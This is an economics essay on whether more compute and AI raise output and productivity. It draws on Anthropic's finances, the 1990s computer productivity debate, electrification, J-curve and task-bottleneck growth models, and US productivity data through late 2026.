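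But most of the compute was not used to serve customers. Kahn puts spending on computing and infrastructure for research and development at $9.7 billion in the same six months. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts total compute spending at only $8.9 billion, less than a third of it for serving customers. The two reports evidently divide the costs differently, but in both, most of the spending is on research. Much of that research is for future models, so nobody can yet compare its cost with the revenue it will bring.

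Revenue also grows for reasons other than capability. If a company tries Claude in one office and then adopts it in ten, Anthropic's revenue from that customer rises tenfold without any improvement in the model. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast but that most US firms still use AI lightly or not at all. This kind of growth therefore has plenty of room to continue, but it must slow once most potential customers have signed up.

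Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by about 4.6, slightly less than the usual annual growth in frontier compute. The elasticity may therefore exceed one only during a brief period of rapid adoption.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter does not seem to come from selling its services too cheaply. In the first half of the year, its revenue was almost seven times the direct cost of serving customers. Nolan reports that the company mainly blames the loss on compute it rents at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under long contracts. The investor newsletter *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the cost of this short-term compute at $5 billion for the quarter. The loss also includes $2 billion in non-cash charges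 for matching employees' donations.

Research costs are harder to disregard. If customers would leave for a rival as soon as Anthropic stopped improving its models, the company has to keep paying for research to retain them. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing quickly.

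About 80% of first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use. Many can cut their usage or leave with little notice, which makes the revenue risky for investors but better evidence of usefulness than revenue from long contracts, under which customers might keep paying for a tool that nobody opens. Still, some businesses may be spending to learn what AI can do, not because it already saves them money.

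When a customer moves $1 million of spending from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises by $1 million, even if Anthropic's model is only slightly better for the job. One company's revenue can therefore grow much faster than the total benefit to users. Competition can also make revenue understate the benefit. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and customers kept that money.

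Revenue is good evidence that a growing number of businesses expect AI to be worth its price, but weaker evidence that they have become more productive. Carollo and colleagues find only small effects on national productivity so far, and attribute the recent pickup in US productivity growth mainly to causes that predate generative AI. Bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy may partly explain why the effects are small.

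### When better models add little

Extra capability adds little when AI or people already do a task about as well as possible. Smith's article in Asia Times gives the example of Terence Tao, one of the world's greatest mathematicians, who is probably no better than other thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant. The AI researcher François Chollet compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, because each improvement matters less as the ball gets closer to a perfect sphere.

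The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events that depend heavily on chance, such as elections, because nobody can predict much of what decides them. Suppose a skilled forecaster's average error is 10 points, of which 9 come from events nobody could have foreseen. Even a perfect model would reduce the error by only a tenth, however much compute it used.

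Smith accepts that individual intelligence may have such limits but doubts that they will limit AI's economic effect. More compute can also run more copies of an adequate model. If there is enough useful work for them, output could grow in proportion to compute even if the model becomes no more capable. AI can also process far more data than people can. Smith suggests that it could monitor everything in a refinery and find the small tricks that now take a company decades to learn.

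Inconsistency can also make a capable model less useful. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into sets of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

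This drop is unsurprising, because four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. The questions were also unusually difficult for AI. The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and the failure seemed absurd. The 86% therefore does not estimate how dependable models are on easy tasks in general.

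The same results are evidence that better models can be worth much more. Among 12 representative models, even the weakest succeeded in at least one of four attempts in 98.5% of the families, so a test of the models' best performance would hardly distinguish them. Their scores on the consistency measure, however, ranged from 19% to 92%. But more computation does not fix every weakness. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less there than with text and symbols.

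Consistency matters most when nobody checks the answers. Suppose a business uses AI to enter 1,000 invoices a day. At 97% accuracy, 30 are wrong, and the staff have to check all 1,000 to find them. If checking takes nearly as long as typing, the business saves almost nothing. At 99.9%, one is wrong, and it may be cheaper to correct it when a supplier complains than to check every invoice. That gain of 2.9 percentage points could be worth more to the business than the first 97. However, the business would not benefit from a model that got better at mathematics without reading invoices more consistently.

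## The computer productivity paradox and its explanations

Solow made his remark about the computer age in a July 1987 book review, just after contrasting "what everyone feels to have been a technological revolution" with the slower productivity growth that had accompanied it everywhere. According to Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998), US total factor productivity grew 1.9% a year from 1948 to 1973, and output per hour grew 2.9%. After 1973, the rates were 0.2% and 1.1%. Yet a dollar bought about 26 times as much mainframe computing in 1987 as in 1972.

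The remark conflates two puzzles: why so much computing added so little to growth, and why growth had slowed at all. Griliches thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem", and the timing supports him, because growth fell abruptly in the early 1970s, when few firms had many computers. Growth might have fallen further without computers.

Triplett suspects that many people also misjudged the pace of change. They saw more new products than ever and expected the growth figures to rise, but growth is measured as a percentage of what already exists. The average American grocery store stocked 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994. Stores added more products after 1972 than before (10,000 against 6,800), but the increase was 111%, compared with 309% in the earlier period.

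### Too few computers to matter

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, asked how big the puzzle was. In 1993, computers made up only 2% of the value of US business equipment and buildings and generated about 0.9% of income. By the cost-share rule, an input with a 0.9% share that grows 25% a year adds about 0.23 percentage points to output growth. They estimated that computers added 0.21 points a year from 1980 to 1992, out of total growth of 2.3%.

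Companies had spent heavily on computers for years, but the machines lost value too quickly for the stock to become large. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate that to be as good an investment as other equipment in 1997, a personal computer had to earn a 4% return each year, plus 30% to cover depreciation and 34% to cover falling computer prices. A $1,000 computer therefore had to bring in $680 a year, of which $640 only made up for its loss of value. Most of what computers added to output went towards replacing them.

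The 2000 paper also changed how it counted old machines. Two three-year-old computers, each half as fast as a new one, can together do as much work this year as the new one. If the owner will scrap them in a year and keep the new one for four, they are worth only about a quarter as much. Measuring the stock by the work it can do, rather than by its market value, gives computers a larger share of income. In the first half of the 1990s, the share averaged 1.4% and the stock grew about 17% a year:

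0.014 × 17% ≈ 0.24 percentage points

Computers' estimated contribution to growth is still only about a quarter of a point. Triplett reports that adding software and computer staff to the 1994 estimates raises the contribution to 0.4 points. Assuming that computers earned unusually high returns raises the contribution of hardware alone to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

Bakos (1998), in *The Productivity Payoff of Computers*, considers the standard estimates too low. Studies of individual firms suggested that computers might earn twice the return of other capital, and Bakos argues that their main benefit was to let firms restructure, a benefit that growth accounting does not capture. Even 0.2 points would be a lot for a single technology in an economy growing about 2% a year. But one firm's return can come at another's expense. A trader who gets news a second sooner may profit mainly because someone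 else loses, and Triplett cites research that, for this reason, found no productivity gain from better information in the stock market.

The small share explains why computers added little to output, but not why total factor productivity was weak, because growth accounting counts additional computers as capital. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* finds no relationship between growth in computer use and growth in total factor productivity across 34 sectors of the US economy.

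Output per hour, by contrast, grew faster in the five manufacturing sectors that came to use computers most. From 1990 to 1996, it grew 5.7% a year in those sectors and 2.6% in the rest of manufacturing. Before 1973, it had grown slightly more slowly in those five than in the rest, at 2.8% a year against 3.1%. Some of the later gap may come from computer makers, which used many computers and were improving their own production very quickly. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if firms were giving each worker more equipment without becoming more efficient in other ways.

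### Waiting for the factory to change

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with the electric motor. Electric power had little effect on productivity in American factories until the early 1920s, four decades after the first central power station opened. If computers followed the same course, Solow had looked for their effect on productivity too early.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts. When they adopted electricity, many owners at first kept much of this system and used each motor to turn a section of shaft for a group of machines. The larger change came when each machine got its own motor. Devine (1983) argues in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy this saved mattered less than the extra output factories got from their workers and equipment.

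*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes the extra output to changes in factory design. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and one department could change its equipment without shutting down the whole plant. But an owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to build a new one, so the change took decades.

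Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, which suggests a common cause. During that decade, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over half to nearly 80%.

Electricity was only one cause of the surge in productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise work and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of new factories and a new labour market, so the forty-year delay cannot be used to predict how long other technologies will take to raise productivity.

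Triplett also doubts the comparison with electricity because computing became more than 2,000 times cheaper in about 45 years, whereas electricity prices began to fall only in the fourth decade of electric power. As a result, computers soon replaced mechanical calculators, while water and steam power long survived alongside electricity. The rapid fall in price is a good reason to expect firms to buy computers quickly, but it does not reduce the cost of retraining a sales department or changing who approves an order.

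Evidence from companies supports the idea that reorganisation takes time. *Estimating the Contribution of Computers to Productivity Growth* used data on 600 large US firms from 1987 to 1994 and found that computers raised output growth even over a single year. In the version that Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt published in 2003, the contribution was up to five times as large over five to seven years. They attributed the difference to new business processes and other investments that firms made alongside the computers. Even if well-run firms are more likely to buy computers, that alone would not explain why the measured benefit grows with time.

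### Benefits that statistics missed

More than 70% of private investment in computers went to trade, finance, property and other services, where output is hard to define. Statisticians estimated the output of banks from the number of people they employed, so measured output per worker could not rise even if computers made bank staff more productive. Griliches thought such measurement problems were the main answer to Solow's puzzle.

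Cash machines are a good example. A machine withdrawal costs a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers make about twice as many withdrawals, each for less money, so the bank saves almost nothing. Customers benefit because they can get cash at midnight, but they usually do not pay for this, so it does not appear in the bank's measured output. The value of this convenience is also limited. One large bank quickly lost many customers when it tried to steer them away from human tellers.

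Poor statistics do not always hide growth. Triplett prefers other measures of bank output to the official ones. In one study that used such a measure, total factor productivity in banking fell, while the official figure for output per hour rose sharply.

For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown after 1973, the errors would also have had to grow. Services accounted for about 43% of final purchases in the private economy, excluding housing. Growth in total factor productivity fell by 1.7 points. If errors in services were the whole explanation, the amount by which statisticians understated growth in services must have increased by about four points a year:

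1.7 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 4

Triplett finds little evidence of any such increase, and a gradual worsening of the statistics would not explain an abrupt slowdown. The Boskin Commission, which reviewed the US consumer price index in the 1990s, estimated that errors in the prices of services added about 0.4 points a year to measured inflation. Even if all of that error had appeared after 1973, it would account for less than a quarter of the slowdown. Mismeasurement could still have hidden much of the contribution of computers, because that contribution was only a few tenths of a point.

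### Less valuable uses

The economist Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the best uses of computers had come early. With a word processor, a typist no longer had to retype a page to correct one sentence. A computer ten times faster does not let the same person write ten times as many letters, because people still think and type at the same speed. Gordon also argued that much of the internet duplicated existing services or helped companies take customers from one another.

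Triplett describes the same principle from experience. As a student, he took his punched cards to the computer centre and waited for the computer. By 1998, the computer on his desk sat idle until he used it. This idleness doesn't prove waste, because computing had become so cheap that it made sense to use it even for things of little value, such as an animated icon to show that a page had printed.

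Some upgrades may have had no value, as in the joke that Microsoft's new software uses up the speed that Intel's new chips add. Triplett notes that users also lost time learning new commands. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion.

The share of income that computers generate offers a rough test of how quickly the uses were running out. The share rises if the value of an extra unit of computing falls more slowly than the quantity grows, and drops if the value falls faster. Oliner and Sichel estimate that it rose from 1.4% in the first half of the 1990s to 1.65% in 1996–98. Feenstra and Knittel found signs that buyers in this period bought capacity they did not yet need, which may explain some of the increase. But companies were still finding uses that they thought worth paying for, even as each unit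 of computing became less valuable.

### The acceleration after 1995

US output per hour grew about 1.6% a year in the first half of the 1990s and nearly 2.7% in the second half. Computer prices, which had already been falling quickly, fell nearly 28% a year between 1995 and 1998, according to Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000). Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled.

Oliner and Sichel, who had found only a small effect in 1994, now credited information technology with most of the improvement. They estimated that computer hardware added about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth in 1996–99, up from a quarter of a point. With software and communications equipment included, the contribution rose from half a point to 1.1 points.

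They attribute almost half a point of the roughly one-point increase in the growth of output per hour to the greater use of information technology throughout the economy. They attribute another quarter of a point to efficiency gains in making computers and the chips inside them, which raise total factor productivity directly. Together these explain about two-thirds of the acceleration. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* similarly finds that producers of information technology, with less than 5% of national income, accounted for nearly half of the surge in productivity growth.

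Other economists reached different totals with similar data. Jorgenson and Stiroh put the contribution of computer hardware at 0.46 points a year and that of software and communications equipment at 0.30. Oliner and Sichel found two main reasons why an earlier estimate by Jorgenson and Stiroh was lower than their own. Jorgenson and Stiroh counted the services of homes and household goods as output, which makes business computers a smaller part of the total, and they assumed that new equipment takes a year to become productive.

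Whelan, in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, credits computers with the entire improvement in productivity growth in 1996–98 over the previous twenty years. The larger estimate comes from a different view of how machines age. A light bulb that lasts exactly ten years loses value every year but gives full light until it fails. Whelan argues that computers, similarly, lose value mainly because their owners will soon replace them, so most measures of the capital stock understate the work that old computers still do.

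Michael Kiley of the Federal Reserve reached the opposite conclusion, that computers had been reducing growth since the mid-1970s. Kiley assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work. While investment was booming, the estimated output lost to this disruption exceeded everything that existing computers produced. Kiley expected computers to add about half a percentage point a year to growth in the long run. Oliner and Sichel thought Kiley exaggerated the temporary costs, since firms have to keep paying for support and training even when their systems are old.

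Gordon accepted that making computers had raised productivity, but not that using them had. In computer manufacturing, Gordon estimated, output per hour grew 35.1% a year after 1995, compared with 25.1% before. Computers also grew from 0.9% of business output to 1.5%. The industry's contribution to growth in output per hour therefore rose by:

0.015 × 35.1 − 0.009 × 25.1 ≈ 0.3 points

Gordon attributed much of the remaining acceleration to the economic boom, because firms get more work out of their existing staff when demand is high. Gordon's first estimate of the lasting acceleration was also 0.3 points, which left nothing for the use of computers to explain. Revised data raised the estimate to 0.5 points.

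None of these calculations directly measures what computers did for the firms that bought them. Oliner and Sichel's estimate, like any based on cost shares, rises when companies buy more computers, even if the purchases were a mistake. The late 1990s are therefore weaker evidence for the benefits of computers than the precision of the figures implies. Still, the acceleration was real, and most explanations that leave out computers could not easily account for its size.

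The elasticities were small even in these good years. Hardware contributed 0.6 points with a 1.65% share, which implies that its stock grew about 36% a year. Even if hardware had caused all of the 2.7% growth in output per hour, the elasticity would have been less than 0.1.

### Why growth faded

The timing became harder to explain after 2000. Companies cut their investment in computers, and both making and using computers contributed less to productivity growth, but productivity kept growing quickly for several more years before it slowed. The economist Chad Syverson calculated that US output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2015.

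The economist John Fernald found that this slowdown began before the recession and the financial crisis of 2008, and that it was concentrated in industries that made information technology or used it heavily. He concluded that the decade after 1995 had been exceptional and that growth had returned to normal.

A one-time reorganisation can raise productivity growth temporarily. Suppose computerised stock control lets shops sell 10% more goods per worker, and shops take ten years to adopt it. Productivity across those shops grows about one percentage point a year faster during that decade. Once every shop has the system, the extra growth ends, but productivity stays at its higher level. Faster computers would extend the extra growth only if they made another reorganisation of similar value possible.

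Slower investment also reduced the measured contribution of computers, and official computer prices fell more slowly than before. Part of the slowdown in price declines was due to an error in the microprocessor index. Free online services might also account for some of the missing growth, depending on how much they are worth to users.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson combined the ideas of delay and mismeasurement in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new technology, a company has to redesign its procedures, train its staff and develop new products. These efforts create intangible assets, which can be useful for years but are invisible and hard to sell. National accounts count some of these assets, such as software, but leave out most others.

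While companies are building these assets, statisticians count the labour that goes into them but not the assets themselves, so measured productivity is too low. Later, when the assets help to produce ordinary goods, statisticians count the extra goods but not the assets used to make them, so measured productivity is too high. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like the letter J.

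Suppose a company's 100 employees make $10 million of goods a year. In the first year, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the company's procedures around new software. The new procedures are worth the $1 million of output that the company gave up. In the second year, the ten return to production, and the procedures add $1.1 million to output before becoming obsolete.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
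|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $11.1 million |
| New procedures created (uncounted output) | – | $1.0 million | – |
| Contribution of the procedures (uncounted input) | – | – | $1.1 million |
| Measured productivity | 100 | 90 | 111 |
| True productivity | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls 10% and then rises 23%, while true productivity never changes. The company has made an investment that earned a 10% return. A J-curve therefore doesn't prove that a technology is unusually valuable, since any large investment in uncounted assets can produce one.

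In a whole economy, different companies build and use these assets at the same time. The error in measured productivity growth is then roughly:

(uncounted assets' share of inputs × their growth) − (uncounted investment's share of output × its growth)

Both growth rates are relative to the rest of the economy. When a technology is new, investment grows quickly from almost nothing, so the second term is larger and measured growth is too low. When investment levels off, the stock of assets keeps growing for a while, and measured growth is too high. Kiley's model included the same disruption, but treated it as a cost of installing computers rather than as investment in a useful asset.

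Because nobody records these assets, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer their size from the stock market. If a company with $1 more of computer equipment has a market value several dollars higher, they attribute the excess to intangible assets that accompany the equipment. They estimate that counting the assets connected with computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017.

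That correction is large for the level of productivity but modest for its growth, adding less than 0.4 percentage points a year if spread evenly over 40 years. It also depends on investors' judgement, because a high share price can reflect monopoly profits or excessive optimism as well as useful procedures. A large gap in 2017 could explain why growth slowed after 2005 only if growth was understated more after 2005 than before.

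### Delay or a permanently small effect

Weak productivity figures soon after a technology arrives could mean that its benefit is delayed or that it will always be small. Company data are more useful than national totals for telling which. If the benefit is delayed, a company's gains should grow for years after it buys the technology, and companies that reorganise should do better than similar ones that bought the same equipment without reorganising. If the benefit is permanently small, time and reorganisation should make little difference. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results for large firms fit the delayed benefit better.

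Under the J-curve, companies should first spend heavily on training, redesign and other uncounted work, and measured productivity should then rise as that spending levels off. The years just after 2000 fit this pattern, because productivity grew quickly while investment in computers was weak. Later years fit it only if companies had begun another round of uncounted investment. To test this, economists would need records of how much time employees spend redesigning work rather than doing it.

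The cost share is another way to check whether large benefits are still to come. A falling share would be hard to reconcile with such benefits, but a rising one would not be conclusive, since companies can overspend for years.

People who expect a delayed benefit should say when it will arrive and how long it will last, since otherwise no amount of slow growth could prove them wrong. In 1999, David and Wright saw signs that productivity growth would speed up, and it was fast for the next five years. But the surge that accompanied computers ended within about a decade, whereas by their account electrification helped start an era of high growth that lasted until the 1970s.

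## Bottleneck tasks and the productivity record of the AI years

A hospital that uses AI to write discharge letters in seconds can treat only a few more patients than before, because it is still limited by its nurses, surgeons and beds. If such bottlenecks limit the gains from AI, those gains could stay small even after firms have reorganised around the technology. The productivity figures to late 2026 fit this explanation about as well as they fit the view that larger gains will come once firms have reorganised.

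### When half the tasks become free

The effect of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of an input leads firms to use about 5% more of it relative to the other. Because the quantity rises by less than the price falls, the cheaper input's share of spending shrinks. Economists call such inputs complements.

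A standard formula for the output of two groups of tasks is:

output = [a × X^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × Z^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here X is the amount of work in the tasks that AI speeds up, Z is the amount in all other tasks, a is a weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 0.5, the exponents all equal −1. If X and Z both start at 1 and each group accounts for half of costs, the formula becomes:

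output = 1 ÷ (0.5/X + 0.5/Z)

Suppose AI multiplies X while Z stays at 1:

| Work in the AI tasks (X) | Total output | AI tasks' share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

As with Amdahl's law, the work that does not speed up limits total output. Even if the first group of tasks becomes free, output only doubles. By the cost-share rule, the last column is also the elasticity of output with respect to X, which falls from 0.5 to 0.01 after two tenfold increases in X.

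Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general result. If tasks that make up a share s of costs become free, output is multiplied by:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (about the share of software in US GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (a rough figure for all cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
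| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

At an elasticity of one or more, there is no limit. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks. But nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly for AI, and the results in the table depend heavily on it.

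The formula also leaves out a potentially large gain because it holds Z fixed, as if the people who used to do the newly free tasks stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, Z would double and output in the first example would quadruple. For cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be about 78% instead of 19%. Accountants cannot all become nurses or electricians, at least not quickly, so the true figure probably lies between the two.

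### Baumol's slow-growing sectors

The economist William Baumol described a similar problem in the 1960s, using the performing arts. A Beethoven string quartet takes four musicians as long to perform now as it did when Beethoven wrote it. But concert halls must pay musicians enough to keep them from leaving for industries where productivity has risen, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people keep buying both, a growing share of spending goes to the sector that improves slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows towards that sector's rate.

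Computing may have become one of the fast sectors that shrink in this way. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet information technology's share of US business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0%.

A falling share is more consistent with a bottleneck than with a delay, but most of the decline came before generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues point out that software-related assets, which include AI models, have been earning a rising share of income.

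### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when output depends on all of them. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When a firm switches a task to machines, the two cost the same, so the firm gains nothing from the switch itself. The benefit comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If US firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the private business sector would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. On this account, applying ever more computing power to the same tasks adds little to growth, and long-run growth depends on automating new tasks.

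The estimate rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated them by different dates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The calculation would then no longer show that automation contributed much to growth.

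For the future, they add a feedback loop. Automation speeds up research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They run the model at two speeds:

| | Machines improve as in all private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | almost 10% a year by 2040 |
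| Result | Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant | Incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so the second result means only that growth accelerates until the model breaks down. If people always have to do even 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, 0.5% a year. But in the slower version, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for about 75 years, so nobody could tell from the next few decades of growth figures which path the economy was on.

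Growth explodes if the following ratio is above one:

(people's own improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth

The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If people improve 0.5% a year, growth starts at 3% and the elasticity is 0.3, an automation rate of 1.7% gives a ratio of about 1, and a rate of 4% gives about 2. A difference of about two percentage points in the automation rate therefore separates slow acceleration from an explosion.

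Much of the disagreement between economists and people in the AI industry concerns this rate. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, accepts much of the analysis but thinks automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

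*Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes Kevin Warsh, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, as saying that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average. Jones and Tonetti's model allows AI to raise growth by speeding up research, but research has weak links of its own. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a standard calculation, inverting a matrix. Computers do it very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of such links.

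The model has a fixed list of tasks, so it treats every invention as a better way of doing an existing task. Jones and Tonetti considered adding new kinds of goods but decided this would complicate the model and leave many of its predictions the same. But if AI's main benefit is new products, a calculation based on the cost of existing tasks could miss most of it.

### If AI does the bottleneck work itself

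A spreadsheet does arithmetic for an accountant, but someone still has to talk to the client, find the missing invoice and sign the accounts, so buying more computers does not give the firm more accountants. Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI may differ from earlier computers in this respect. An AI that could do the whole job would act as an additional accountant, and the firm could add more by buying more servers.

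In the two-group example, output stops at 2 because Z is fixed. If compute can also do the work in Z, a firm can expand both groups together, and doubling both doubles output, whatever the elasticity of substitution between them. The limit therefore holds only if people alone can do the work in Z.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) works out what would follow if AI could do every kind of work. Restrepo, a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, divides work into two types. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size without limiting growth elsewhere.

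Restrepo assumes that every job can be done with some finite amount of compute, even if it is very large, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. If only people produced energy, it would become scarcer relative to other goods as compute increased the output of everything else. Its value would rise until it was worth using compute to produce more. The same reasoning applies to all bottleneck work, so compute eventually does at least part of each kind.

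Once it does, people and compute contribute to output by addition. If all work is bottleneck work, the formula is:

output = A × (Q + H)

In Restrepo's model, the elasticity of output with respect to compute is Q ÷ (Q + H), where Q is the economy's compute and H is the compute it would take to reproduce everyone's work. As Q grows, this elasticity approaches one, so output eventually grows in proportion to compute. The model is therefore one of the clearest cases for proportional gains.

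Growth would not become proportional as soon as AI could do every job. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. For about 340 million Americans, H would be at least 3.4 × 10^24. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States had AI compute equal to 10.7 million H100 chips in 2025. At roughly 10^15 operations a second each, those chips would perform about 10^22. That is less than a three-hundredth of the minimum for H, so the elasticity would be about 0.003.

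If US compute kept growing about threefold a year, it would match the lower figure for H in about five years and the higher one in about nine. The elasticity would be one half when compute matched H. These dates are very rough, because the compute needed to do a person's job may be far more or far less than the brain uses, and the formula applies only once AI can do all the bottleneck work.

The first assumption is harder to accept. For physical jobs, Restrepo counts robots and energy as part of compute, but building robots takes materials and factories as well as chips. He also argues that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. A patient might prefer an AI to a human therapist if the AI knew them perfectly and was always available. Some patients surely would not, but therapy could still be supplementary work, which does not hold back growth.

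Restrepo also finds that faster growth in output would bring workers little further gain. Wages would stay positive and average more than before such AI arrived, but they could not exceed the cost of the compute needed to do the same work. As the economy grew, labour's share of income would fall towards zero, and almost all further income would go to owners of compute.

These results are consistent with Jones and Tonetti, whose model also produces explosive growth once machines can do every task. Restrepo describes where the economy ends up but gives no dates, and Jones and Tonetti argue that getting there could take decades. The slow growth of the AI years so far is compatible with both.

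### US productivity to late 2026

Output per hour in US business outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly figures are volatile. Over the year to that quarter, it rose only 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the three quarters before must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%.

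Productivity is still growing faster than it did earlier this century. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) puts growth at 2.7% for 2024, compared with an average of between 1% and 1.5% a year since the early 2000s. In early 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in 2024 and 2025 but left its output estimate unchanged, which raised its estimate of average productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

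Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve, thinks the gains from AI are already visible in such figures. He has a $400 bet with Robert Gordon on how fast productivity will grow this decade. Gordon doubted that using computers had raised productivity much in the 1990s. The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects the gains from AI to underwhelm.

The timing is evidence against AI having caused most of the improvement. The business cycle began at the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. In a review published in November 2026, the Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues attribute the pickup mainly to earlier causes. In related research, Bontadini and colleagues date the acceleration from 2017 and attribute about half of it to making and using software. Growth in the latest year was no faster than the average for the cycle, even though firms were using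 far more AI than in 2020.

Brynjolfsson could still be right that AI has helped, because growth might have slowed without it. National totals cannot settle whether it has, because an effect of a few tenths of a point would be easy to miss in figures that move by several points from one quarter to the next. Carollo and colleagues themselves think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that most of the change in the labour market is still to come.

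The boom in building data centres makes the figures harder to interpret because it raises output and demand before anyone benefits from the AI they run. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November that the boom was pushing up inflation and that any relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

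### Large gains in a small part of the economy

The clearest sign of faster growth is in the information sector, which includes publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector's average growth since 2010 was 7.7%.

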